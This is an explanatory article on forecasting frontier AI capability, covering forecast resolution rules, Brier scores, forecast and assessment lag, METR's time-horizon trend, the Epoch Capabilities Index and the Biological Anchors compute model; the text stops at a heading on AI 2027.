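# Forecasting frontier AI capability, and whether forecasts and assessments lag behind it

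## What is an AI capability forecast, and when does it lag?

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date. Governments use them to judge when rules and safeguards must be ready, investors to decide where to put money, and AI companies to plan research. Most forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The field is young, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares its computing-based models to early climate projection because both involve high stakes, poorly understood dynamics, and few events to check a forecast against.

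A forecast lags when the capability arrives before the forecast date. Many people believe that AI forecasts regularly lag. Testing this belief requires specifying which error to measure and in what unit, because a forecast can be wrong about several things and its errors can be measured in several units.

### What people forecast

The simplest target to forecast is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A forecaster predicts the best score that any model will have reached by a given date, such as 31 December. A milestone forecast predicts when a model will reach a particular achievement, such as a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other forecasts concern the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled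 human would take. Economic forecasts are about revenue, jobs or growth.

These targets can be reached decades apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. In American factories, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its adoption. So a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at human level or above) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The wording of the forecast question matters as much. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116.

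### Why every forecast needs a resolution rule

A resolution rule sets out in advance how to decide what happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus calls its rules "akin to a legal contract". Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?"; a better one is what score the country will get in a named report on political freedom in 2050. The rule also has to cover questions that can't be resolved as planned. Metaculus declares a question ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, annuls it when a key assumption has failed, and scores neither kind. These problems are more likely with long-range questions because the world has more time to change. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that depends on a news outlet that later closes.

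Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a benchmark score is an observation rather than a property of a model, and depends on the version of the test, the prompts and tools, the computing budget, the grading method and the date. Changing any of these may change the score even if the model stays the same. When the evaluation group METR revised its time-horizon test, Costa compared seven models measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Seven models is a small sample, and the uncertainty is wide. Still, a forecast that does not name the test version leaves room for dispute about whether it came true. A forecast should also say whether unreleased models count, since a capability may exist inside a company for some time before the public can test it. Economic forecasts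 have a different problem, because the statistics they predict can be revised after publication. The forecasting site GJ Open, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, uses the first published figure and ignores later corrections unless a question states otherwise.

Milestone forecasts are the hardest to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, gave AI a 20 percent chance of writing from scratch, within the year, a paper that could get into a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Cotra thought this met the milestone until several people objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she calls the outcome ambiguous,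 though "beaten in spirit". She also could not settle whether AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, because every component seemed to exist but she knew of no documented case.

Making a forecasting question more precise can make it less useful. GJ Open acknowledges a tension between questions that anyone can score and questions that matter, because a narrow rule may not capture how the event actually happens. Metaculus' *Question checklist* includes a check on whether a question forecasts the named source more than the "true answer". Cotra also points out, about her own list, that tasks that are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI. If that holds generally, cleanly resolved forecasts are skewed towards the kind of task on which AI advances fastest.

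### Ways of making a forecast

In a survey, many people, usually AI researchers, answer the same questions. Surveys collect the opinions of people who know the technology, and a large sample shows how much they disagree. But the answers are sensitive to how the questions are worded, and most respondents have no track record as forecasters.

Forecasters build a track record in tournaments, where entrants answer a fixed list of questions and the organisers score them once the answers are known. The best often win prizes. Researchers use these results to identify superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. That skill may not carry over to a technology without precedent, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill relative to technical knowledge.

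A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, so a shift in the answers comes from people changing their minds rather than from a different sample. The main one for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

Prediction platforms accept forecasts continuously. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and change it later, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if the event happens, and the share price serves as the probability. Markets react quickly, but few traders want to tie up money in questions that take decades to resolve.

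Trend extrapolation appears to avoid relying on opinion. The analyst plots past results and extends the curve, assuming that whatever drove the progress will continue. Model-based forecasts also specify a mechanism behind the progress. The best-known example, Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, estimated when computing power comparable to estimates of the human brain's would become affordable, and put the median date of transformative AI around 2050. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to such a model's biological assumptions shift its forecast by decades.

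### Medians, ranges and calibration

Most forecasts assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, which counts AGI as having arrived once most of the panel agrees that it exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. A median year is one that arrival is equally likely to fall before or after. Newspapers tend to quote only the 2050 figure, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent. Arrival in 2041 would be earlier than the median but within the stated range, so it would not show that anyone had forecast badly.

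Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70 percent chance, about 70 of them will happen. When the forecasts are ranges, about half the outcomes should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and about as many should land above the median as below it. A single outcome isn't enough to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

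The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. GJ Open adds up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice as large, and a 70 percent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 there.

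Forecasters do best under this rule by being honest. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 70 percent, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, while an overconfident 90 percent gives 0.25, the same as stating 50 percent.

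The Brier score and squared errors in forecasts of test scores don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, because squaring removes the sign. Suppose two forecasters each predict scores of 60 percent on two benchmarks. The results are 70 and 50 percent for the first forecaster and 70 percent on both benchmarks for the second. Their squared errors are identical, but their signed errors (outcome minus forecast) average zero and +10 points, so only the second has been underestimating on average. For forecasts of dates, underestimating progress gives a negative signed error, because the capability arrives earlier than predicted.

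### Forecast lag and assessment lag

Forecast lag is how much earlier a capability arrives than forecast. If the median forecast for a milestone was June 2028 and a model reaches it in June 2026, the forecast lag is two years.

Assessment lag is the gap between the AI that a published assessment describes and the frontier when somebody reads it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identifies three sources of this gap in academic papers: researchers test an old model, test a cheap version when a stronger one is available, or don't report settings that affect performance. In its hypothetical example, a clinical study published in 2026 tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor believes the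 headline. Nobody has acted unreasonably, but the doctor never learns which model was tested or with what settings. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a conclusion based on an old model isn't necessarily wrong. The newest model might fail the same test, and only a new trial can show whether it does.

Outdated evidence about current AI capabilities can make forecast dates too late. If a forecaster mistakes an assessment of the frontier as it stood nine months ago for a current one, his forecast starts too low. Even if he has the rate of progress exactly right, every milestone will arrive nine months before he expects. If he also underestimates that rate, the error grows the further ahead he forecasts.

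The same mechanism can also put a forecast ahead of actual progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research more than it was. One of its authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the slope of progress had been about as expected, but the whole line was lower than forecast.

### From points to months

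The error in a benchmark score forecast is measured in points, but anyone preparing for a capability wants to know how many months off the forecast was. Converting points to months depends on how fast scores were rising.

Take an invented benchmark. In January a forecaster predicts that the best model will score 50 percent at the end of December. The actual best scores run as follows:

| End of month | Best score |
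|---|---|
| June | 27% |
| August | 43% |
| October | 60% |
| December | 75% |

The signed error is 75 − 50 = +25 points, which looks like a bad failure. Yet scores passed 50 percent in late September, so the forecast lag is only about three months. (In this example the ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubles every two months. Going from 1:1 to 3:1 takes 1.6 doublings, or 3.2 months.)

Suppose scores on a second benchmark rise by only one point a month. The forecast is again 50 and the outcome is 56. That six-point miss is a lag of six months, nearly twice the lag of the first forecast. In both cases, dividing the miss in points by the points gained per month approximates the lag fairly well. A small miss can also mean a long lag near the top of a test, where the curve flattens. If scores on the first benchmark kept following the same curve, the seven points between 90 and 97 percent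 would take 3.7 months, longer than the 25 points between 50 and 75.

In real records, scores change only when somebody tests a new model, so they rise in steps, and the date they cross a predicted level depends partly on release schedules. When a forecast was too low, the lag in months is known at once because the score has already passed the predicted level, but when it was too high, the delay is unknown until the capability arrives. An average taken too soon therefore includes the early arrivals and leaves out the overdue ones.

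### Too slow, too fast, or neither

The most vivid evidence supports the view that forecasts underestimate the pace of AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), Karnofsky describes an economics professor who bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029, and who conceded three months later. Cotra expected her forecasts for software tasks in 2026 to be roughly right, but within two months she judged them much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). If this view is correct, signed errors on test scores should be positive on average across all forecasts, including the unremarkable ones that nobody retells. Karnofsky cautions that designers tend to pick tests that are neither trivial nor hopeless for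 current models, and such tests are bound to show fast progress as models improve.

Those who think forecasts predict AI progress too early can point to a longer record of past predictions. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which expert forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, although the data behind that pattern are limited. The claim that forecasts are too early is mostly about major milestones and effects on society, and it can be true even if forecasts of test scores are too low.

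The remaining possibility is that forecasts are often wrong but in no consistent direction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters of AI progress in 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. One person's errors can also vary by field. In August 2026, Cotra found mathematics well ahead of her predictions, and logistics and video roughly on track. An average error near zero would fit this hypothesis, but it would also fit two strong biases that cancel out, with test scores ahead of the forecasts and economic effects behind them. Anyone averaging signed errors therefore has to do so separately for each type of target.

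## How do trend lines turn test results into forecasts?

A trend line needs a scale that stays the same for years, but most AI benchmarks don't last that long. They saturate, meaning the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them, and researchers move to a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, nobody can forecast scores on the tests that will challenge the models of 2035, because those tests don't exist yet.

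Two measures are designed to get around this. METR's time horizon grades tasks by how long they take people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how hard many benchmarks are by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of them.

### From human working time to a doubling rate

METR's method starts by timing people on tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, that take people between about a second and 30 hours. An easy task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour one is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The human testers were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric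 mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The researchers had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated them.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

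*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of β and *h* that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. If five times is typical, a model with a two-hour 50 percent horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on 24-minute tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical, the model should also succeed 20 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks.

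A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not, as people often assume, to how long the model can work alone. The AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

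METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight trend line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For the 12 frontier models that Kwa and colleagues measured, released between 2019 and early 2025, it doubled every 207 days (95 percent confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

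The choice of an exponential curve is a judgement, though METR did test it. On the data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a specific date. METR rejected curves that level off because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, tiny differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a reasonable ground for not fitting such a curve, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

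Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.2 years at 207 days per doubling. Counting from March 2025, that gives their central estimate of mid-2029. Their 80 percent interval was only about two years wide. It accounted for noise in the choice of tasks and models and in the runs themselves, but not for a possible change in the trend, which they counted among the largest sources of uncertainty.

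### What happened to the trend after 2025

The trend later sped up, and the paper by Kwa and colleagues contained a hint of this, since models released in 2024 and early 2025 seemed to be improving faster than the long-run trend. If that faster trend held, models would reach a one-month horizon around 2027, but Kwa and colleagues trusted it less because it was based on seven models. By October 2026, METR's own fit for models released since 2023 showed the horizon doubling every 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours.

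Two data points allow a rough check. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Growing from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is about 4.2 months per doubling, somewhat slower than METR's figure. The gap isn't alarming, because the result depends heavily on which two points are used. Starting a month later with o3's 110 minutes gives 4.9 months. Starting from one hour in March gives 3.8 months if the 27-hour model came out in September rather than November.

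The bigger problem is that the two ends of this comparison come from different tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. If the new tasks are easier or harder for AI than their length suggests, the 27 hours will be too high or too low in the old units. A twofold error in either direction would add or remove one doubling, so the recalculated doubling time could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 5.3 months.

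Even with that much slack, the original trend line was too slow. At 207 days per doubling, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about eight hours by November 2026 and would not have reached 27 hours until late 2027, a lag of about a year. Halving the 27 hours to allow for the change of tasks still leaves a lag of about five months.

Forecasts made today are just as sensitive to the choice of slope. Going from 27 hours to the one-month horizon of 167 hours takes 2.6 more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models will reach that horizon in September 2027. If growth fell back to its 2019–2025 pace, they would reach it in May 2028.

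### Slope and level

The slope of METR's line is more trustworthy than the height of any point on it. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without making it steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by reanalysing METR's data with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

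If METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, the recorded times for long tasks are too short. This would understate recent models' horizons relative to those of older models, and so bias the slope too. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this and has asked METR for it.

A forecast date depends on the trend line's level as well as its slope. A 2.3-fold difference in level is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by about eight months at the old pace and four at the new one. The faster AI improves, the less a given error in level shifts the date.

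The choice of which people to time can matter more. Kwa and colleagues also tested AI agents on a small set of METR's own programming jobs. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A one-month horizon therefore means a month of work for a skilled newcomer. If the same ratio held for long projects, the horizon would have to double another 2.3 to 4.2 times to match a month of a maintainer's work, which would take 8 to 15 months at the current pace.

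METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubt that we can learn much about real work from the horizons.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Timing people is slow and expensive, and the ECI does without it. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who fitted a single equation to the scores of many models on many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

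*s* = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

The score *s* is a fraction between 0 and 1, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. This is the same S-shaped curve as METR's, but METR measures difficulty by timing tasks, while here a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed scores.

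No model has to take every test. Suppose an old model scores 60 percent on an easy benchmark and the newest model scores 70 percent on a hard one, with no test in common. If a third model took both and scored 90 percent on the easy benchmark and 30 percent on the hard one, its scores show how much the two differ in difficulty, so the old and new models can go on one scale. With many such overlaps, the index can cover more years than any single benchmark stays in use.

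The ECI's units are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention, and it sets GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale isn't based on human times, an ECI of 160 doesn't give a reader the rough idea of what a model can do that "27 hours" does.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so their difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The change at Anthropic is larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*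 quotes METR's finding that, on the company's own version of the index, its models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This finding covers only one company, and the frontier as a whole may have moved differently.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives better evidence of a general acceleration because it tested trends by their predictions. The researchers fitted several curves to part of the record of four capability measures, then compared how well each curve predicted the rest. A curve with many adjustable parameters can fit the past closely and still predict poorly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

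### Why scores need log-odds

Forecasters can also use the ECI equation to predict the score on a single benchmark. A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so a straight line through past scores will eventually predict an impossible score. Forecasters therefore usually convert each score to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, which has no upper or lower limit. In the ECI equation, this conversion turns the S-curve into α(*C* − *D*), so log-odds rise in a straight line if capability rises steadily. Forecasters extend that line and convert the result back to a percentage.

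The table shows an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, with the frontier rising by 14 ECI points a year. The straight-line forecast extends the change between the two previous years' scores.

| Year | Frontier ECI | Log-odds | Score | Straight-line forecast | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | −2.8 | 6% | | |
| 2 | 136 | −1.4 | 20% | | |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 50% | 34% | +16 |
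| 4 | 164 | 1.4 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 5 | 178 | 2.8 | 94% | 110% | −16 |

The pace of progress never increases in this example, but a straight line drawn through the scores is 16 points too low in year 3. By year 5 it is 16 points too high and above the maximum possible score. Designers tend to release a benchmark while scores on it are still low, so most forecasts for a new benchmark start in the bottom half of the curve, where straight lines are too low. Forecasters could therefore underestimate some test scores because they use the wrong scale, even if they are right about the pace of AI progress.

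Log-odds can also mislead, because they magnify small differences near the ends of the scale. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer moves a score from 98 to 99 percent, which adds 0.7 to the log-odds, or half a year of progress in the example. Errors in the answer key matter for the same reason. If 3 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model stalls at about 97 percent, and its log-odds stop rising even though its ability may still be improving. Multiple-choice tests also need an adjustment at the bottom of the scale, since guessing among four options earns about 25 percent.

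Costa shows how much the choice of scale can matter, using six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gap between two models on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about the same size on MMLU-Pro (a slope of 0.98), so MMLU-Pro looked uniformly harder. With the same twelve scores in percentages, the slope was 1.31, as if MMLU-Pro spread the models further apart. Costa adds that log-odds aren't the only correct choice merely because scores are bounded, and six models are too few to settle which scale is right.

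### Where trend lines break

METR's set of tasks for measuring the time horizon also became saturated, although the measure was supposed to avoid this. In January 2026, METR released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks. METR acknowledged in its announcement (2026) that few of them were beyond the latest models, and in its progress report for February 2026 it called the new set "nearly saturated".

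If a test has no tasks that a model fails, the results can't show where its success rate drops to half, and the 50 percent point on the logistic curve becomes a guess about tasks that aren't in the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at a rate of one doubling every 129 days. The estimate was also sensitive to technical details. METR lowered it from about 14.5 hours to 12 after finding a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

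Longer tasks, such as those METR added in November, are the obvious remedy, but a professional needs more than three working days for a single attempt at a 27-hour task. Some work is also hard to score this way. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. When models have a success rate of zero on a task that people must judge by hand, forecasters have no starting point for a trend line.

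Changing the test can also change the slope of the trend line. In Costa's comparison of seven models on METR's two versions, each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. This is a slope of 1.206 between the logarithms of the horizons, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of exactly 1 would mean that the new test multiplied every horizon by the same amount and left the doubling time unchanged. At 1.206, a doubling time of 207 days on the old version becomes about 172 days on the new one without any change in the models. An analyst who joined old measurements to new ones would therefore see an acceleration partly caused by the switch. The size of this effect is unclear. Dropping one model at a time moved the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent departure from a slope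 of 1 would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

The horizontal axis of METR's chart also has a weakness. It shows release dates, which stand in for the things that improve AI, including computing power, data and better algorithms. A slowdown in one of these wouldn't be visible in advance from a line drawn against dates. Plotting capability against the computing power used in training would help, but little public data is available for this. Costa compiled a record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, whose developers keep the trained model to themselves, including every one released in 2026. The 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, all had compute estimates but no METR horizon.

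This audit is a preprint by one author, who chose the systems himself and describes them as a sample rather than a census. Costa found no time horizons for open-weight models, but this may partly be because he counted only measurements from Time Horizon 1.1. METR's update log lists several open-weight models that it measured in 2025 on the original version, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The lack of compute figures for closed models is less likely to result from his choices, because the companies decline to publish those figures.

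Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR's test. Those 52 share the same tasks, human completion times and fitting procedure, so a flaw in any of these would affect all of them. Adding more models to the chart wouldn't reveal the flaw.

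## How do models predict when AI will reach a given level?

Some forecasters try to model the causes of progress, which a trend line leaves out. Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report derives a date for advanced AI from the growth of affordable computing. The models behind *AI 2027* add a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The errors in both came mainly from their estimates of how fast AI research advances.

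### Biological Anchors

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. She estimated how many FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, it would take to train such a system. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Nobody knew how many operations transformative AI would take, so Cotra used estimates based on biology. One is the computing a human brain does as a person grows up. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (about 30 years), the total is 10²⁴, ten times that of GPT-3. Another is all the computing done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to estimates between these two. According to Epoch AI's explanation of the report, she assigned a 10 percent probability to all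 the estimates being much too low.

The rest of the model concerns how fast the affordable amount grows. Developers can spend more money, and each dollar can buy more operations. They can also find better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the operations, each operation is worth twice as much, so forecasters multiply the actual operations by this efficiency gain and call the product effective compute. With constant growth, the wait in years is

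*T* = log(*N*/*A*) / log(*c* × *a*)

where *N* is the effective compute needed, *A* is the amount available today, *c* is the yearly growth factor of physical computing and *a* that of algorithmic efficiency. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single numbers, and her median fell in the early 2050s.

The anchors attracted much of the early criticism. David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020 and objected mainly to its "ecumenical" way of combining them (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). The anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so their weights matter a great deal, and no measurement determines those weights. A different input, which had seemed almost routine, later proved the most wrong.

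### The error in algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30 percent a year. In 2025 John Crox compared her inputs, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But efficiency had grown by 200 percent a year. Over five years, that multiplies efficiency by 243, compared with 3.7 at the rate she assumed.

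Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times fewer operations than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time because image recognition is a narrow task with a clear benchmark, and she expected slower gains on something as broad as transformative AI. She also wrote that she had done "very little research" on this and that other readers might reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

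Her adjustment explains only part of the error. A halving time of 16 months means growth of 1.7 times a year, so using the paper's figure unadjusted would have closed less than a third of the gap (on a logarithmic scale). The larger problem was the paper's evidence, which came from matching a 2012 image model. By 2019 that was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the obvious improvements. Later research found that measured efficiency growth can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

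The formula shows how this affects the predicted date. The table gives the wait in years from 2020, assuming an illustrative 10¹²-fold gap between GPT-3's 10²³ operations and a requirement of 10³⁵.

| Yearly growth of physical computing | Efficiency 1.3× (Cotra) | Efficiency 1.7× (her main source) | Efficiency 3× (Epoch AI's data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 33 | 25 | 16 |
| 3.6× | 18 | 15 | 12 |

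The 1.8× in the first row was chosen to reproduce Cotra's median. She expected spending to slow down eventually, which no constant rate can capture exactly. In that row, correcting the efficiency figure alone brings the date forward from about 2053 to about 2036. In the second row, which uses Epoch AI's estimate of how fast physical computing has actually grown, the same correction brings the date forward by only about six years, because efficiency matters less when the supply of chips grows faster.

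In a post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, judges Cotra's median to be about twenty years too late. He blames the efficiency figure and several smaller errors in the same direction. He bases the twenty years on current forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and not on an actual arrival date. The post-mortem shows that one measurable input was far too low, but whether the median itself was wrong remains unresolved. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

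### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

New figures from Anthropic suggest that efficiency matters even more than the post-mortem assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments.

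If outsiders overestimate the computing behind recent models, they probably underestimate efficiency growth too, because they measure it by comparing how many operations an old model and a new one needed for the same performance. If they think a new model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 10²⁶, and their figure for the old model is right, they underestimate the efficiency gain by a factor of three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) had already estimated efficiency growth at about sixfold a year, higher than earlier work.

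Kaplan's statement covers only Anthropic and doesn't give compute figures for individual models. Anthropic may also be unusual. Co-founder Sam McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Kaplan's data are a problem for any forecasting model that assumes inputs convert into capability at a fixed rate. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. By contrast, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had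 fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, but its models' capability scores had not accelerated to match.

### AI 2027 and the feedback loop

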